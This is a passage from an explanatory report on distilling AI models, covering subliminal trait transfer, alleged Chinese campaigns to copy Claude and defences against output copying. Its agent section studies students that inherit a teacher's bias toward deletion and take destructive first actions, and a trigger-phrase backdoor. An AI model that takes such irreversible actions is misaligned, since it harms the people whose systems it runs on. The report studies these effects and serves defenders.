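4. Train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the cat. Cloud and colleagues found that this required the teacher and student to share a base model. A likely reason is that training on a teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, so if both started from the same weights, the student can pick up the teacher's other behaviours too. In a model with different weights, the same adjustment would have no particular connection with cats. If the effect worked between any two models, a copier could acquire a private model's hidden flaws, and perhaps some of its caution, from data that looks entirely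 neutral.

Later experiments mostly support this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass a preference for cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen models, and found no transfer in either direction. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found weak transfer between different base models. A related effect, in which the teacher writes ordinary answers instead of numbers, crosses between models more easily. Feng and colleagues favour the explanation that such answers still contain faint hints of the preference, which would make the effect closer to ordinary learning.

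The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When given the same standing instructions as in training, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals. Without any standing instructions, it mentioned them in 13%, not far above the 9% baseline.

The training method matters even more. Many copiers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) because it costs less. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student with the smallest LoRA add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% when all the weights were trained on the same lists. Nief and colleagues conclude from results like these that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues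 disagree, because other ways of limiting how far the weights move also strengthen the effect. In their experiments, training all the weights also transfers the preference, but it requires far more data.

An outsider who copies a private model usually has to start from a different base model, so little should leak through this channel. It is a larger concern for a lab that trains a new version of a model on the outputs of another version with the same base.

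### Agents that inherit a bad habit

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, gave a small Llama model a bias towards deletion by training it on 150 tasks for which deleting something was the right response, such as dealing with a spam account. They then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files or generating reports. They discarded every plan that contained a word associated with deletion or named a destructive tool, and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

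The test tasks were ambiguous, such as dealing with a suspicious file, so both destructive and harmless actions were plausible. In one version, the agent only proposed a plan. In the other, it could investigate first, and its actions took effect in a simulated system. A control student learned from a teacher trained in the same format but on reversible actions.

| Model | Destructive action first, plan only | Destructive action first, simulated system | Simulated runs ending in destruction |
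|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control student | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The control student matters because distillation of any kind made the agents quicker to commit to an action, which was sometimes destructive. A student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks chose a destructive action first in 16.4% of the plan-only tests. When the agents could investigate first, the rate of destructive first actions fell almost to the original Llama's for both control students, but not for the student of the deleting teacher.

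The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three repetitions of the plan-only experiment gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Dang and colleagues also had another model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction, and it removed one of 1,200. Retraining without that plan raised one student's rate from 8.8% to 27.8%, which is hard to explain except by chance.

They could not work out how the habit passed through. The filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans and almost none of the control teachers', so the set of remaining tasks may have carried information that no single plan contained. But the effect also appeared in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most of the data.

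The students nearly always obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase. Its students did not inherit that behaviour, though the teacher had learned it less firmly.

Most of these experiments used a teacher and student from the same model family. The one test across families used a Llama teacher and three Qwen students. The students' rate of destructive first choices rose from 16.2% to an average of 25.5%, with two rising above 35% and the third falling to 3.6%. The test had no Qwen control student. Among the Llama models, distillation from a harmless teacher had added 6 to 15 points, so distillation itself could account for the whole 9-point rise.

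## The campaigns to copy American models, and how much they gained

There is good evidence that Chinese companies building competing models have collected outputs on a very large scale. By Anthropic's count, they have had about 200 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service. For comparison, the largest dataset of reasoning traces that Guha and colleagues used to train a student model had 1.2 million examples. Nobody has published a measurement of how much collecting outputs improved the companies' models, and estimates of its importance range from a useful supplement to the core of their strategy.

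### Anthropic's counts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said it had linked each campaign to a company with high confidence, using IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity.

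Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and checked the campaign's timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

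In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic published a much higher figure for Alibaba and accused three more companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
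|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |
| SenseTime | None | No figure | |

All these figures are minimums. The June and September counts for Alibaba overlap, so they can't be added together. At least 122 million of the exchanges in the September count weren't in the June count, either because they happened later or because Anthropic hadn't yet attributed them to Alibaba.

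The September periods also differ so much in length that the totals are a poor way to rank the campaigns. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's 250,000. Alibaba averaged 1.6 million and peaked at nearly 3 million.

According to Anthropic, Alibaba mainly wanted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on software engineering and other long tasks, and used it to train three generations of Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered hidden reasoning through a weakness that sounds much like the one Panfilov and colleagues reported.

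Outsiders can't inspect the logs behind any of this. The division between companies is also less certain than the total, because some of the accounts Alibaba used carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too. Still, Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies using distillation to extract capabilities from American models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She testified months before the largest figures came out.

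### Bought transcripts and rerouted customers

A company can collect Claude's answers without writing the questions. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which got them from intermediaries that pass customers' requests to Claude and keep copies. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own intermediary, which offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax. Anthropic infers that the intermediary's purpose was to gather training data. That is plausible, though reselling access can also be a business in itself.

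In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests that customers had sent to its Kimi models, and returned Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. It saved at least some of the answers and extracted reasoning from them for training. DeepSeek did something similar with selected requests from people using its models in coding tools.

Xiaomi's own models answered its customers, but the company later replayed their sessions through Claude to produce training data. Most of this traffic to Claude began when a free trial of one of Xiaomi's models was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to attract sessions suitable for replay.

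The customers probably didn't know that an American company was receiving their data. One, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked the model to analyse one person's surveillance records, thinking it was Kimi. Another was working with data from a Russian defence agency and exposed live passwords for a government database.

Real requests make good training material because they are varied. Models trained on agent transcripts learned more from new tasks than from repeated attempts at the same ones, and a company with many customers gets new tasks every day for free.

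Rerouting could also have misled people testing these models, because anyone who evaluated Kimi or DeepSeek through the developer's own service while it was rerouting requests might have received some answers from Claude. Anthropic doesn't say that this affected any published score, and tests on downloaded weights would avoid the problem.

### Other accusations, and the replies

OpenAI has complained about Chinese distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Google published a report on distillation attacks around the same time. Toner notes that all three American companies judged that the activity breached their terms of service.

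On September 30, OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of running the core of a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Downing (2026) reports in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that OpenAI had logged 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts. OpenAI had begun disrupting the campaign in July. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot. Anthropic had described Moonshot doing much the same to Claude that summer, which makes the accusation more credible. But American laboratories share information about these campaigns, so the two companies may not have reached their conclusions independently.

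The US government made its own accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote to federal agencies about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

China's commerce ministry rejected the American allegations on September 9 as groundless and without legal basis. Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

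The ministry is right that distillation is common, as Anthropic and Toner both say. But that doesn't address the complaint about fake accounts and breached terms, or the traffic that Anthropic attributes to particular companies.

The accused companies have said less. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times published its article on the June accusation, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian said the allegations came from anxiety about losing technological dominance.

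### The American agencies' advisory

The strongest claim about the importance of copying comes from *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September 8 advisory from the NSA (the main American signals intelligence agency), CISA (the American government's cybersecurity agency) and the FBI. The agencies say distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu (as Z.AI) and StepFun. Anthropic's reports don't mention StepFun. The agencies also say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

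The advisory infers the importance of distillation from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company might go to great lengths to collect outputs that bring a modest improvement, especially if they are cheap. The advisory doesn't estimate how any model would have performed without distillation.

Some of its details are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It says DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of the Claude, Gemini or Grok models on the list came out.

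The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025. If so, the period should run until at least the autumn, and the list gives little information about how DeepSeek built the original R1, the model that made it famous.

The older OpenAI models on the list, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, didn't write long reasoning traces, so R1 could not have learned its most striking ability, long reasoning, from them. OpenAI's o1 could have been more useful to copy, but it isn't on the list, and OpenAI hid its reasoning. DeepSeek says R1 learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, and that is still the better explanation. Outputs from American models could still have helped at other stages.

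The advisory calls DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. The figure is certainly incomplete, and DeepSeek's technical report had already said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. But buying the data might not have added much. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to train R1's students. If they had come from an American API, at 10,000 tokens each and a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, they would have cost about $80,000. Developing the teacher model cost far more, but its developer paid for that.

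Moonshot's list also includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, so using its outputs hardly counts as extracting something restricted.

The accusations may still be true despite these problems. Intelligence agencies often know more than they can publish, and the advisory lists specific aims for DeepSeek, such as improving legal work and coaching, that could have come from internal documents. But the errors are a reason to give the advisory less weight on exactly what each company took and when.

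### Whether Fable 5 could have taught Kimi K3

The advisory also says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 launched only 37 days before Kimi K3, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Kimi K3 came out on July 16, so Fable 5 launched on June 9. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, and they returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Fable 5 was therefore available for about 18 of the 37 days before Kimi K3's release.

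Eighteen days is enough to collect a large fine-tuning dataset. Moonshot would have had 4.5 million exchanges in that time at its average rate for May to July. If each contained 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, the total would be 9 to 45 billion tokens, from about the size of OpenThoughts3 to several times larger. Training on that text once would take at most 0.3% of the computing needed to train the same model on 15.5 trillion tokens, the amount that the software company Miraflow gives for the earlier Kimi K2.

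But Fable 5's outputs could have improved only the last stage of Kimi K3's training. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes far longer than 18 days to plan and pretrain, and Moonshot's launch scores came from a model it had already trained by July 16.

Anthropic's account also fits poorly with the claim. Anthropic says the campaigns it attributed to Chinese laboratories after February targeted its Opus models, and that only one case of illicit distillation involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. The only attempt on Fable that it describes is by Zhipu, which gave up because the model's cybersecurity safeguards interfered. The agencies may know of traffic that Anthropic missed or chose not to discuss, but the public evidence that Moonshot used Opus is much stronger than the evidence that it used Fable 5.

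### How much data 151 million exchanges would provide

Anthropic doesn't say how long the exchanges were. Assuming 2,000 to 10,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million would contain:

151 million × 2,000 = 0.30 trillion tokens

151 million × 10,000 = 1.51 trillion tokens

| Material | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| Alpaca's dataset (2023) | 10 million |
| OpenThoughts3, a public set of reasoning traces | 10 billion |
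| Alibaba's exchanges with Claude | 300 billion to 1.5 trillion |
| Pretraining of Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion |

Alibaba's collection would thus be very large for fine-tuning, at 30 to 150 times the size of OpenThoughts3, but small for pretraining, at 2% to 10% of the text used to pretrain Kimi K2. At $10 per million tokens, it would have cost $3 million to $15 million.

Even the lower figure may be too high. An agent sends the model a new request after each tool result, so one task can produce dozens of exchanges. Pan and colleagues trained on transcripts that averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens. If Alibaba's exchanges were all turns in similar transcripts, they would amount to about 8 million transcripts and 150 billion tokens. Counting all the text in each request would give a much larger total, but mostly because agents resend the earlier conversation each time. Long reasoning traces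 would raise the estimate, and today's agents often work for much longer than those in the transcripts.

The advisory reports "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" for all six companies. That is much less than Anthropic's count implies, though both could be true if the agencies were giving a loose minimum.

### Why volume does not measure gain

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a model improved, partly because many of them weren't training examples. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges in one ten-day period in June to Zhipu, and most of them cleaned up text that Zhipu had already extracted. Moonshot used some of its exchanges to answer its customers. Alibaba had Claude help with its training infrastructure and research on model design, and SenseTime had it write distillation software. This engineering help could speed up both companies' work without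 Claude's answers becoming training data.

A few well-chosen exchanges can also be more useful than many ordinary ones. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report, but it asked Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning and to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. OpenAI logged 16,000 requests, far fewer than the millions of exchanges Anthropic reported. If all of those requests had succeeded, they would have produced nearly as many traces as the 17,000 that Li and colleagues used to more than triple their student model's competition mathematics score.

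Adding data usually brings smaller and smaller gains. Muennighoff and colleagues got almost as much from 1,000 selected traces as from 59,000, and Ludwig and colleagues' student model gained about 1.3 points for each doubling in the number of transcripts. If that rate held, going from 1 million to 151 million exchanges, a little over seven doublings, would add about 9 points, but nobody has tested whether it holds at that scale.

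The result also depends on how well the student model can use the material. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reports from a discussion with Lambert and Raschka that the strongest model may be a poor teacher, as Yang, Tao and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.6. It also reports that a provider can't easily tell from API traffic whether a customer intends to train on the answers.

Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, agent work and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This is consistent with published experiments, such as one in which Yang, Lieret and colleagues closed 65% of the gap to Claude with about 5,000 transcripts. But Anthropic doesn't say how large its gains were, which student model it used or how the gains compare with those from an open-weight teacher.

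The students in most public experiments were also far weaker than the models of a leading Chinese laboratory, which has its own reinforcement learning and strong models to learn from. In Singhal and colleagues' comparison at NVIDIA, which is closer to that situation, transcripts added only about 3 to 7 points to a model that also received extensive agent training. Gains of that size would matter to a competitor, but they are much smaller than those of students that started with almost nothing.

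### Whether copying explains China's small lag

The argument that Chinese companies gained a lot from copying American models starts with computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Yet the best Chinese models are only about three months behind the public frontier. Something has to make up for the difference in spending, and the companies put a lot of effort into collecting the outputs of American models.

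In February, Anthropic argued that Chinese advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It said people were wrong to take these advances as proof that export controls on chips had failed, and that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips anyway. Anthropic has long supported export controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. The explanation may still be right, but the company has provided much better evidence that the copying happened than of how much it helped.

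A follower can make up for a shortage of computing power in other ways. It already knows that something is possible and can skip many failed experiments, even without querying the leader's model. It can also read published research, hire people who know how the leader works, and design more efficient models. Some Chinese companies use chips they aren't supposed to have.

Moonshot credits Kimi K3 to its own engineering. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes two changes to how the model handles attention and combines information from its layers. Moonshot said that these changes, along with a sparser design and better training and data recipes, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for Kimi K3's predecessor. That figure doesn't compare Kimi K3 with American models, and Moonshot hasn't disclosed its training data, so the better data recipes could include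 distilled data.

Several outside experts have sided with Moonshot at least in part. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation and to the model's technical innovations. These comments came in July, before the more detailed accusations of September. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who heads the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. The model had topped one of Arena's coding leaderboards, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5.

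A student model that beats its teachers must have learned something elsewhere, or at least combined several teachers well. But one leaderboard is weak evidence that Kimi K3 was better overall, because Arena ranks models by people's preferences, and Gudibande and colleagues showed that an imitation model can easily impress people with its style.

In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks distillation from Claude, probably mainly from Fable, clearly contributed to Kimi K3's performance but accounts for nowhere near all of it. After allowing for the model doing better on benchmarks than in practice, he thinks it performs roughly as one would expect from a Kimi model of its size. A preliminary, unofficial estimate of its overall capability fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

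That is good evidence against a sudden leap from copying Fable 5, but much weaker evidence against distillation in general. Earlier models on the trend may have benefited from distillation too, and a lab that copied every American generation to the same extent would also produce a smooth trend.

The White House and some of its critics disagree about how good the copies are. In its April memo, the White House said that distilled models don't match the original's full performance, but can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but no longer always holds, and cites the hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. If he is right, distillation may have given these models a start, but their developers have since made improvements of their own.

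Toner's testimony fits this mixed evidence best. She told senators that distillation clearly gives Chinese developers a boost, but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they can follow American companies so quickly. It lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, mostly by providing data, but can't produce a whole model. She considers several other factors at least as important, including the inventiveness of Chinese scientists. American secrets can also leak through hacking and insider theft. She also said that the size of distillation's role isn't clear from public information. Anthropic's later figures show that the campaigns grew enormously after she spoke, so the boost may have grown too.

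Some people who study the US-China gap have not settled on an explanation. In September, Lambert and Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, discussed whether distillation explains it (Lambert, 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*). Lambert opened by stressing how uncertain they both were about where AI was heading.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, published on December 1, divide Chinese capability into two parts. One is homegrown and comes from domestic chips, talent and data. The other derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models for everyday work. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly significant and because American companies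 could do something about it.

They also ask what would happen to the gap if American laboratories slowed down. If much of Chinese progress comes from American outputs, today's lag is misleading, because a pause in the United States would also slow Chinese laboratories, which would soon run out of better models to copy. If their progress is mainly homegrown, they would keep going and could take the lead.

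### What would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to train two copies of the same strong open-weight model, one on a sample of the exchanges that Anthropic saw and the other on the best open-weight teacher's answers to the same prompts. Both copies would then get the same reinforcement learning. Anthropic has the exchanges, so it could run this experiment and publish the scores without releasing the data. A large difference in scores would support its claim about Chinese progress, while a small one would suggest that Alibaba and the others could have done nearly as well by training on answers from open-weight models.

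The accused companies could settle more of the question by disclosing what their models were trained on. Without that disclosure, outsiders can compare how much the models improved at different skills. Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning. If copying mattered a lot, a company's next model should have improved more in those areas than in others, and more than the models of companies that copied less. MiniMax would be a good test case because Anthropic observed its campaign before MiniMax released the model. The comparison would still be imperfect because every laboratory is also working hard on coding agents without Claude's help.

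Amazon, an American open-weight developer, has far more computing power than Moonshot, and nobody has accused it of a covert campaign against Claude. Yet in early December its Ergo model was nearly twice as far behind the frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Distillation could explain the gap, but Moonshot may also be better at building open-weight models, or it may have tried harder to build the most capable one, whereas Amazon designed Ergo to be cheap and fast.

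Restricted models also offer a partial test. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Yet *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in September that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in hacking ability. Copying Mythos can't explain that, unless Anthropic missed it. But according to Anthropic, before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu had another American laboratory's best model work on hacking exercises and collected its solutions. GLM-5.3 may therefore have gained some of its hacking skill from that model.

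The most informative evidence may be how far Chinese models lag behind American ones as access tightens. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, the lag should grow by months, and the companies that relied on it most should fall back the most. If it is a supplement, the lag should barely change. OpenAI began disrupting the campaign against its reasoning in July, and Anthropic introduced new protections for Claude's reasoning with Fable 5.1. By December 3, Raschka's measure showed no obvious widening. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as far behind as Epoch AI had estimated for open-weight models in October 2025.

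It is too early to conclude much from this. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could reach nine months, but attributes this to chip controls as well as the crackdown on distillation. If the gap does grow, its size alone won't show which was responsible. Comparing companies would help, since some depend more on foreign chips and others more on the outputs of American models.

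The companies also still have the data they collected before the restrictions. They can train new models on it, then use those models' outputs to train later ones. The loss of access would show up gradually, and most clearly in skills that American models acquired only after the data was collected.

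## Making outputs harder to learn from

A provider can hide its model's reasoning, but it still has to send customers useful answers. Since 2025, researchers have proposed ways to alter a model's outputs so that they remain useful to people but teach a student model little. These defences look strong against a copier who trains on the outputs as received, but much weaker against one who adapts to the defence.

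### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, changed how the teacher picks each token. A provider doesn't know which model a copier will train, so the method uses a small stand-in for it, the proxy:

1. Measure the proxy's error on a set of problems, and find the small change to its weights that would increase the error fastest.
2. Make a second copy of the proxy with that change, which leaves it slightly worse at the problems.
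3. At each point in an answer, compare the probabilities that the two proxies give every possible next token.
4. Raise the teacher's probability for tokens that the worse proxy favours, and lower it for the others.

The adjusted probability of a token y is proportional to

exp( log p(y) / τ + λ · d(y) ), where d(y) = (log q′(y) − log q(y)) / ε

Here p is the teacher's probability, q the original proxy's and q′ the worse proxy's. ε is the size of the weight change, the temperature τ controls how random the sampling is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Training on a token with a high d(y) should make a student slightly worse at the problems. The first two steps happen only once, but each token then requires two extra runs of the proxy.

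Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, τ is 1, and λ · d(y) is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second. The rule multiplies the probabilities by 0.61 and 1.65, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.46 and 0.54. If both tokens can lead to the right answer, the output remains almost as useful to the reader.

The teacher in the experiment was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the teacher could keep 70% accuracy while producing traces that left the student worse than before distillation. Making the teacher's sampling more random did the same damage to the student only once the teacher's own accuracy had dropped to 20%.

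But 70% is a poor result for this teacher, which solves about 87% of the problems without the defence. Customers would get more than twice as many wrong answers. The published examples also show the reasoning becoming less coherent as accuracy falls. At a teacher accuracy of 82%, a sample trace reads normally apart from a few stray words. At 71%, another opens with the word "fiber" repeated many times and an apology for not being able to help with painting charges, then solves the problem correctly. At 28%, much of the text is nonsense in several languages.

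### Retraining the last layer or rewriting the trace

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, retrained only the teacher's final layer, the matrix that turns hidden vectors into token scores. The training keeps the final answers correct while pushing the reasoning away from what proxy students would predict. It takes 100 steps and adds nothing to the cost of each answer. These are the changes, in percentage points, for the same 7-billion-parameter teacher and two students with about a billion parameters each:

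| Test | Teacher | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

The paper is unclear about the baseline for the students' losses. Its text measures them against students of an undefended teacher, but a caption measures them against the students before any distillation. If the caption is right, a copier would do better to keep the original model than to train it on the data, and the table doesn't show how much the copier would have gained from an undefended teacher.

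The defense is also sensitive to its strength setting. At a third of the default strength, the protection was modest, and at about three times the default, both the teacher's and the students' performance fell to near zero. A typical defended trace contains more expressions of doubt and more redundant checks than an undefended one. In a rare failure, the teacher wrote meaningless reasoning in mixed languages and still gave the right answer.

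A provider can also have another model rewrite the teacher's reasoning before release, without changing the teacher itself. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose rewriting instructions, scored each by how much it reduced the performance of proxy student models, and used the scores to propose better ones. The best instruction cut students' accuracy by as much as 61%, leaving them below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, and the drop was larger for more capable students.

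Surprisingly, the teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. The rewriting model had corrected the teacher's mistakes, which it could do because it was much larger, with 120 billion parameters to the teacher's 7 billion. A laboratory protecting its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting, so it probably wouldn't see this gain, and it would have to pay to run a second model on every trace.

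*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to limit the damage by changing only a few influential parts of each trace, which keeps the rest coherent and makes the defence harder to notice.

### Copiers who adapt

Most of these tests assume that the copier asks each question once and trains on every reply equally. Even then, *DistillGuard* (2026) found that most of the nine defence configurations it tested gave limited protection.

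Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested a copier who estimates how useful each collected trace is and gives the better ones more weight in training. This takes no additional queries. They also proposed a cheaper defence, a product of experts, which samples from a blend of the teacher's and a proxy's probabilities:

p(y)^(1−γ) · q(y)^γ

The blend plays down tokens that the teacher rates much more highly than the proxy does, since those are the likeliest to teach a student something. A higher γ gives the proxy more influence. On GSM8K, with the same teacher and student as in Savani and colleagues' experiment, the results were:

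| Defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the adaptive student's score by about five points. It also lowered the teacher's score by about five points, so the provider's own customers got worse answers, and they waited almost three times as long for them. The tradeoff was a little better on MATH, where the teacher lost less than a point and the adaptive student about two, but generation took nearly four times as long.

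Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, reached a similar conclusion by varying what the copier could do. Simple cleaning of the collected traces recovered much of the lost accuracy, and at the milder settings, doubling the number of queries recovered nearly all of it. They argue that assuming one query per question makes no sense, because an honest customer who gets a wrong answer will also try again. The defence did even worse when the copier could write the opening of the model's reply. Some APIs allow this, but Anthropic removed the option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

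A serious competitor would also train the student with reinforcement learning after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a Qwen student of half a billion parameters. They tested three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings nearly matched one that had learned from clean traces. They also beat a student trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the altered traces had still helped. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, but it made the teacher too inaccurate for any provider to sell.

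Their explanation is that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes those successes reliable. If a defence only makes the student less reliable, the copier can fix that with reinforcement learning. The students were tiny by commercial standards and were tested only on mathematics, but large developers do normally combine the two kinds of training.

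Rewritten traces have held up better so far. Ma and colleagues found that paraphrasing them before training made the student models even worse, as did a training method that emphasises the most informative steps. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) reports that its stylistic changes survived a stronger paraphrasing program. But such programs only reword the text. A copier could instead discard the altered reasoning and have a good open-weight model write new reasoning that leads to the same answer.

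Zhang and colleagues object that trace inversion never uses the original trace, so altering the trace doesn't prevent it. Only wrong answers would interfere with it, and those would hurt customers too. Their reasoning is sound, but in their experiments a strong helper model seemed to supply most of what the student learned. Making a copier discard the real traces could therefore still put the copier at a disadvantage.

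Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that a copier may lose little by not having a model's real reasoning. They had a weak model expand the reasoning summaries of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini into full traces, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on them. After reinforcement learning, it did about as well as a model trained on the real hidden reasoning. If this holds for large models, both hiding and altering the reasoning would make a copier do more work without protecting much of the ability.

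### Watermarks that survive training

A provider that can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. A statistical watermark makes a model slightly favour a secret set of tokens. Readers don't notice, but someone who knows the set can count how often its tokens appear. If those tokens make up half of ordinary text, 10,000 tokens of unwatermarked text should contain about 5,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,300 would be very hard to explain by chance.

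A student trained on watermarked text can pick up some of the same preference, an effect that *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) calls radioactivity. The provider can then look for the mark in the student's outputs without seeing its training data.

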